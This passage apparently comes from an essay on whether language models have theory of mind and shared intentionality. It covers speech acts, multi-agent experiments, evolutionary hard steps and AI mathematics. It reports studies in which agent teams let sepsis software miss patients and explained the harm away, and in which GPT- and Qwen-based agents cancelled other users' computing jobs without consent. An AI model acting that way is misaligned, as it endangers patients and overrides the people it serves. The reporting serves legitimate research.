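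The philosopher Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that it cannot. His argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a correlation and knowing what would happen if someone intervened. In Murcia, in Spain, church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had held prayers for it within the past month. Economists explain this by drought, which led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. Praying was a sign of rain to come, but it didn't bring any:

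P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain).

The "do" means that someone makes the prayer happen regardless of the weather. The correlation alone cannot reveal whether prayer causes rain or drought causes both. Tiehen then reasons as follows:

- Language models learn only correlations from text, so they do not understand causes.
- Theory of mind is a theory of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, so models lack it.
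- A speaker who asserts something intends the listener to form a belief by recognising that intention, as in Grice's analysis. Nobody can intend this without a concept of belief.
- Models therefore cannot assert anything, and for similar reasons cannot request or promise either.

This argument requires only that models lack intentions about other minds, not that they lack intentions altogether. Tiehen attributes the models' success on false-belief tests to the statistics of words such as "belief" and "want".

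The first step is the weakest. Pearl's point applies to a system that has only correlations, such as those in the Murcia church records. But a language model can also learn from the economists' explanation of those records, and from many reports of what happened when people changed one thing and left the rest alone. Agents also intervene themselves when they edit a program to see what happens. In the experiments by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 usually succeeded in creating false beliefs through its actions, which is hard to do without some grasp of how seeing leads to believing. GPT-4o's failure to apply one consistent theory of mind fits Tiehen's picture better, so his conclusion may have been closer to the truth for older models.

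Tiehen acknowledges that other theories of speech acts could allow models to perform them. On one such theory, an assertion expresses the speaker's belief and need not be intended to affect the listener's. Leighton builds his account in *Do LLMs Speak?* on this sort of disagreement. A strict follower of Grice does not count a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" as a speaker, but a philosopher who ties meaning to social practice may count the answer as a real contribution, because people can draw conclusions from it, challenge it and correct it.

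Leighton thinks we can describe what models do without settling which theory is right. He notes that a strict reading of Grice would exclude a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". In his view, models take part in language because they respond to its norms, for instance by correcting themselves when someone challenges them. But he thinks they do not treat what they say as a commitment for which others can hold them to account, as a responsible person does.

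This is a reasonable way to handle the dispute over meaning, but it does not make a model a committed partner. Even on Leighton's permissive account, models lack the ownership that joint commitment needs. Someone, such as the company that runs the model, may still be answerable for the model's output, just as a firm is bound by the letters its staff send.

### Teams with one goal

A team of agents working on one project has a common goal by design, so it is a good place to look for agents that take responsibility for the whole project. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

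In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No software could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445.

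Teams sacrificed more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But the gap did not consistently grow with capability. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

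Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software as a whole less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to leave the problem to someone else or explain it away. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it.

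This is good evidence for the explanation, but another Claude model identified these behaviours from the transcripts, and it knew how each run had turned out. Although it had to support every judgement with a quotation, knowing the result may still have influenced what it noticed. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

The most reliable approach was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought teams close to the single agent in nearly every case. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the sepsis gap.

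Responsibility diffuses in human groups too. Bystanders, for example, are slower to help in an emergency when others are present. The failures therefore do not show that agents lack a capacity for shared goals that people have. An agent that keeps to its assigned part may also be following instructions, as developers usually want it to.

### Agents that serve different people

Agents increasingly interact with other people's agents without having been given a common goal. Paliskara and colleagues studied groups whose members needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget, a release deadline for software or a clinic's calendar. They compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a separate agent for each person, where the agents could message each other. For the first two settings, the table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, it gives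 how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one.

| Setting | Model | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
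| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Some of this gap is due to differences in what the agents knew. The coordinator saw every request, while the others had to find out what their peers needed. In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders for food or travel, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent this request, but in a third to a half of cases it paid before receiving the message. A simple check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders without changing the agent's motives, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them.

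Other failures look more like a lack of initiative. When groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every group size. In the clinic, Opus 5 often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked a later day to avoid moving someone's routine appointment. Explicit instructions to book urgent patients the same day, and to act on information from any caller, raised its success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. The agents could serve the group, but did so much more reliably when told explicitly what that required.

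A group can get a better result without cooperating better, though. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without their consent about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 never did. Sessions with such interference usually produced more value in total, but users could not rely on a partner that breaks commitments whenever doing so would raise the total.

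## Whether a social hard step in evolution would also be hard for AI

If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce shared intentionality, AI developers might expect trouble at the same point. The inference has three premises:

1. The social change behind language was improbable for evolution.
2. Some particular obstacle made it improbable.
3. The same obstacle stands in the way of AI.

It is far from certain that evolution faced a social hard step, because the timing of human evolution allows for at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, and possibly none. Even if there was a social hard step, whether it would also be hard for AI depends on what the obstacle was. Conflicts of interest between individuals may have delayed evolution, or the right brain circuits may have been hard to evolve. A social mind may also need a body, caregivers and live interaction.

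### Hard for evolution, hard for engineers

Shulman and Bostrom examine an argument in the opposite direction, that if evolution could produce human intelligence without great luck, engineers should not find it extremely difficult either. They point out that this argument requires some confidence in engineers, which has to come from outside evolutionary theory. Someone with enough of that confidence would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

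Even if everything that was easy for evolution is also easy for AI, it does not follow that what was hard for evolution will be hard for AI. An adult can lift anything a child can, but may also easily lift things the child cannot.

Engineers also have several advantages over natural selection. They can aim directly for intelligence, whereas selection often worked against it because a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of selection instead favored traits that helped in contests with parasites. Selection can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, but an engineer can start again. Engineers can also skip whole stages, such as developing the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity.

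A hard step would seriously hinder any attempt to build AI by rerunning evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year could take up to 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached about 10^16. If only one planet in a million got past the social step, developers would need a million such simulations on average. Shulman and Bostrom expect that better methods would save many orders of magnitude, but they cannot say how many.

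Unlike evolution, the developers of language models started with text by people whose ancestors had already taken the social step. A burglar who would need a million years to open a safe by trial and error can open it in seconds if he finds the combination written down. How much of the solution the text contains is a separate question, which matters only if the step was hard because the solution was hard to find.

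### Conflicting interests

Under Roberts's condition, a speaker benefits on balance from informing a listener only if the speaker has a large enough stake in the listener. The rare event may have been whatever gave human ancestors such a stake in one another.

Developers do not face this obstacle, because they choose what to reward. They can train a model to inform people even though the model gains nothing by it, without waiting for a change in the food supply to make partners indispensable. Establishing a shared code, the problem Prokopenko and colleagues describe, is also much easier for developers, because they can copy one trained model into thousands of agents that already know a language.

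Conflicts of interest return in other forms, though. Raters may reward answers that please people rather than help them, and agents that serve different users inherit those users' disagreements. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how evolution dealt with such conflicts when cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies. The body or colony came to control what its members experienced, so that cooperation became the better choice for each of them. AI researchers have tried something similar by having one agent set the incentives for a group of selfish learners.

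There are two reasons to expect that this step would also be difficult for AI. First, cooperation that researchers design by hand tends to be brittle and to break down in unfamiliar situations, according to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues. Second, in nature the parts of a collective usually became simpler as the whole took control, because simple parts are easier to control than clever ones. Some castes of social insects have smaller brains, for example. Developers want clever agents, so they cannot easily make them simpler.

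These are real problems, but the hard-step model can't be used to estimate how hard they will be to solve. It deals with how long evolution takes on a planet, where cooperation could not evolve until it benefited those who cooperated. Developers instead have to specify the cooperation they want and then check that they have got it.

### Whether text contains the social mind

If evolving the mental machinery for tracking beliefs and common ground took a lot of luck, and evolving the motives did not, AI developers would also have to find that machinery, unless a model could learn it from text.

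Lupyan et al. (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that language is a compressed description of the world that many generations have worked on. Its vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that are much easier to learn than to invent. Very few people, if any, could have invented number words on their own, but children learn them easily. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a culture that uses numbers. A network that has to predict text does better at that task if it learns what produced the text, including how people see things and what they think causes what.

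Researchers had long assumed that a learner needs certain abilities before it can acquire language, such as working out what a speaker implies and seeing that anyone who understands "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". An untrained network can do neither, and Lupyan et al. point out that language models acquire both by learning from text. The networks are not specially designed for this, since the same basic design also learns to classify images.

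Training a language model on text can produce a mechanism for simple belief tracking. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama keeps track of who believes what using a "lookback mechanism" that nobody designed.

None of this shows that the machinery was easy to evolve, just as a student learning calculus in a year doesn't show that calculus was easy to discover. Lupyan et al. suggest comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data, which would help separate the two questions. They predict that the networks trained without language could match the abilities of other animals but would struggle with a sophisticated theory of mind. The agents in Kovač's simulated worlds fit this prediction, since they learned without language and could not extend what they knew about pointing. But they were very small networks, so their failure is only weak evidence.

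### What text leaves out

One objection is that text records the products of shared attention but not the process. Suppose two biologists spend an afternoon over a microscope, pointing, disagreeing and looking again, until they agree that a smudge is a dividing cell. In their paper, they write "dividing cell". A model trained on the paper learns the phrase, but its training data include none of the glances and false starts that led to it. Most published writing is also for strangers, so its authors avoid relying on common ground that they share only with particular partners.

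Even a complete transcript may not be enough to understand a conversation as well as a participant does. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark showed this in 1989 with the game in which a director describes tangrams to a matcher. Some people heard everything the matcher heard but could not speak, and they arranged the figures less accurately. The matcher could keep asking until a description made sense to her, but the listeners had to rely on whatever description had satisfied her. A language model that learns from transcripts can never ask the speakers to clarify either.

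This objection would explain why models are better at reasoning about characters in stories than at settling on names with a partner. Novels describe false beliefs at length, but they rarely show two people shortening the name of a basket over four rounds. A simpler explanation, however, is that ordinary training doesn't reward brevity.

Scripts, interviews and message threads contain many examples of people misunderstanding each other and then clearing it up. Television scripts were enough for Hua and colleagues to teach two small models to shorten names. Models cannot learn from scripts what people do with their eyes and hands, though they might learn it from video.

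Developers can also train models through live exchanges, not only on records. Vaduguru's group rewarded a model for being understood in exchanges with people, which made it a participant. So text does have a real gap as training data, but the objection does not show that the gap is hard to fill.

### Bodies, caregivers and live interaction

Some developmental researchers would say that adding more data of any kind doesn't address the problem. *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, by Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, responds to a proposal that human babies are helpless for so long because they are learning the way a large neural network does. Under that proposal, infants first learn the regularities in what they see and hear, and only later connect them to action.

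Zettersten and colleagues reply that infants have no such passive phase. Within weeks of birth, babies cry to get something and imitate people. Between two and five months, they start making sounds to get adults to respond, and the responses help them learn the sounds of speech. By three months, their own past actions change what they expect other people to do. Many early words, such as "bye-bye" and "uh-oh", belong to social routines, because infants mostly want to communicate and learn the words along the way.

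Infants who walk earlier also tend to develop language earlier, which seems to be further evidence against the passive account. If infants benefited from a long period of absorbing information before they could act, early walkers should be at a disadvantage later. Unlike an infant, a neural network in training "passively forms statistical representations", without motives or a setting in which to act.

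This account of how infants learn is persuasive, but its implications for AI are less clear. Zettersten and colleagues predict only that computer models without these features will fall short as models of infant learning, and a machine might reach a similar ability in another way. Zettersten also co-authored the paper by Lupyan et al., and the two positions are compatible. Infants may need live interaction to start learning language, and language may then teach them a great deal that interaction alone would not.

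Evidence from people cannot settle whether live interaction is necessary. The Nicaraguan adults without a conventional language failed false-belief tasks, so live interaction was not enough for that ability, at least. But nobody has acquired language without live interaction, so no human case is comparable to a language model.

The description of a passive learner also fits only the first stage of training. Agents trained by reinforcement learning act and learn from the results. But most of this feedback comes from sources like software tests, which don't react emotionally as a person would. An infant who babbles at her father affects what he does next and learns from his response. A chatbot's network, by contrast, usually doesn't change during a conversation, though developers may later use the conversation for training.

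Even if live interaction turns out to be essential, that would not support the argument from evolution. Apes have bodies and mothers, and they interact with each other all day. Human ancestors did too, long before they had language, so a lack of interaction cannot explain why the social step was improbable. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about physical surroundings, which evolution already had but a simulation would have to supply. The difficulty would be specific to AI, and researchers would have to estimate it from experiments with AI.

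### Starting with the culture

The social step mattered so much for humans because it led to what psychologists call cumulative culture. Chimpanzees have traditions, but human knowledge accumulates, as each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute this accumulation to accurate transmission through language and teaching. Language lets a group store knowledge outside any one person's head and change its behaviour much faster than natural selection could. In Tomasello's account, shared intentionality made such a culture possible.

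A chimpanzee that does not share attention with a teacher will never learn algebra, but a language model can learn it from textbooks. Because models start with accumulated human culture, they need not have the social capacity that built it in order to use it. Lacking that capacity should matter most when a task goes beyond existing knowledge or requires a partner.

### Navier–Stokes

The most impressive cases of AI going beyond existing human knowledge come from mathematics in 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. It had been open for roughly 90 years when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents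 took part. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents found the proof in about 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or some 48,000 tokens per message. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each sent about three messages an hour. They spent most of their effort on their own reasoning, but they also wrote to each other steadily for more than three days.

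The agents may have had enough of the social capacities for this kind of work, or the work may depend little on those capacities. Either way, a social hard step in evolution did not stop AI from producing new mathematics.

The result is less informative about which explanation is right. OpenAI gave the agents a shared goal, so the result didn't depend on whether they wanted to cooperate. They also ran on the same internal model, and copies of a model tend to interpret things alike. Finally, a proof can be checked line by line, so a mistake caused by one agent misunderstanding another could last for a while, but not into the finished proof.

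The agents also depended on human mathematicians for more than textbooks. OpenAI began work on September 1, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. One rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent almost a year on related problems and used AI heavily. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The credit is in dispute, but a rumour that a problem can be solved is useful information, and OpenAI got it through human gossip.

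### Freelance work

A second measure, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

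The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Agents can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet the best agent still fails on most of these ordinary freelance commissions. The missing ability may be social, because a freelancer has to understand what a client wants.

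The test cannot support that conclusion, because it leaves out most of the social part of freelancing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also made sure that each brief was complete and went back to the freelancers when something was missing, so people had already found and filled the gaps before an agent saw the project.

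The failures of 2025 also had simpler causes. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Many failures happened because agents could not check how their own drawings, games or web pages looked. Success rates have risen a lot since then, so the causes may have changed.

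Agents still need some understanding of other people. Mazeika and colleagues gave up detailed checklists because an agent could satisfy every item and still produce something no client would accept. To produce acceptable work, the agent has to infer what the client would want but did not write down. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests that this kind of inference is not an insurmountable barrier. It does not show how agents would cope with a client who changes her mind halfway through, or who cannot explain what she dislikes about the first draft.

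### Social interaction as a source of new knowledge

A missing social capacity could matter more as AI gets further beyond what people have written. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that AI's main bottleneck is moving from absorbing data to generating new data. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted the experiment's finding that light behaves like a wave. Models that learn from their own output tend to lose the rarer kinds of example, so each generation has less variety to learn from.

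An agent that explores the world by trial and error generates its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon settles into a routine and learns nothing more. Other agents keep the world changing. A chess beginner who played only against a grandmaster would lose every game and never find out which of her moves were good. If she played against a copy of herself, she would win about half the time, and her opponent would improve whenever she did. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that this kind of pressure, together with lasting relationships and culture, allows one innovation to lead to the next.

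Each of these mechanisms has had only partial success in AI. In two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players settle on a few strategies and stop encountering anything new. Learning from others can also stall, because copying takes less effort than inventing, and if everyone copies, they soon run out of new things to copy.

Navier–Stokes is a partial counterexample to the idea that data is the bottleneck. Mathematicians need no new observations of the world, and a proof checker can tell an agent whether it has succeeded, so agents can generate knowledge without running out of feedback. In biology and engineering, feedback is harder to get because someone has to do the experiment. A fair test of whether the 2.7 million messages support the social argument would compare these agents with an equal number that had the same computing power but could not write to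 each other.

Much of what Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call social interaction also needs no shared intentionality. Cheetahs and gazelles, for example, have made each other faster without any common goal. But cumulative culture relies on norms and institutions that bring people with different aims to work together. If AI progress comes to depend on that, groups of agents would be limited in what they could discover, because agents that serve different people get poor results and teams lose track of who is responsible. However, simple rules and assigned roles removed much of the trouble in those experiments. Developers can copy such arrangements from people, who also depend on them but had to invent them.
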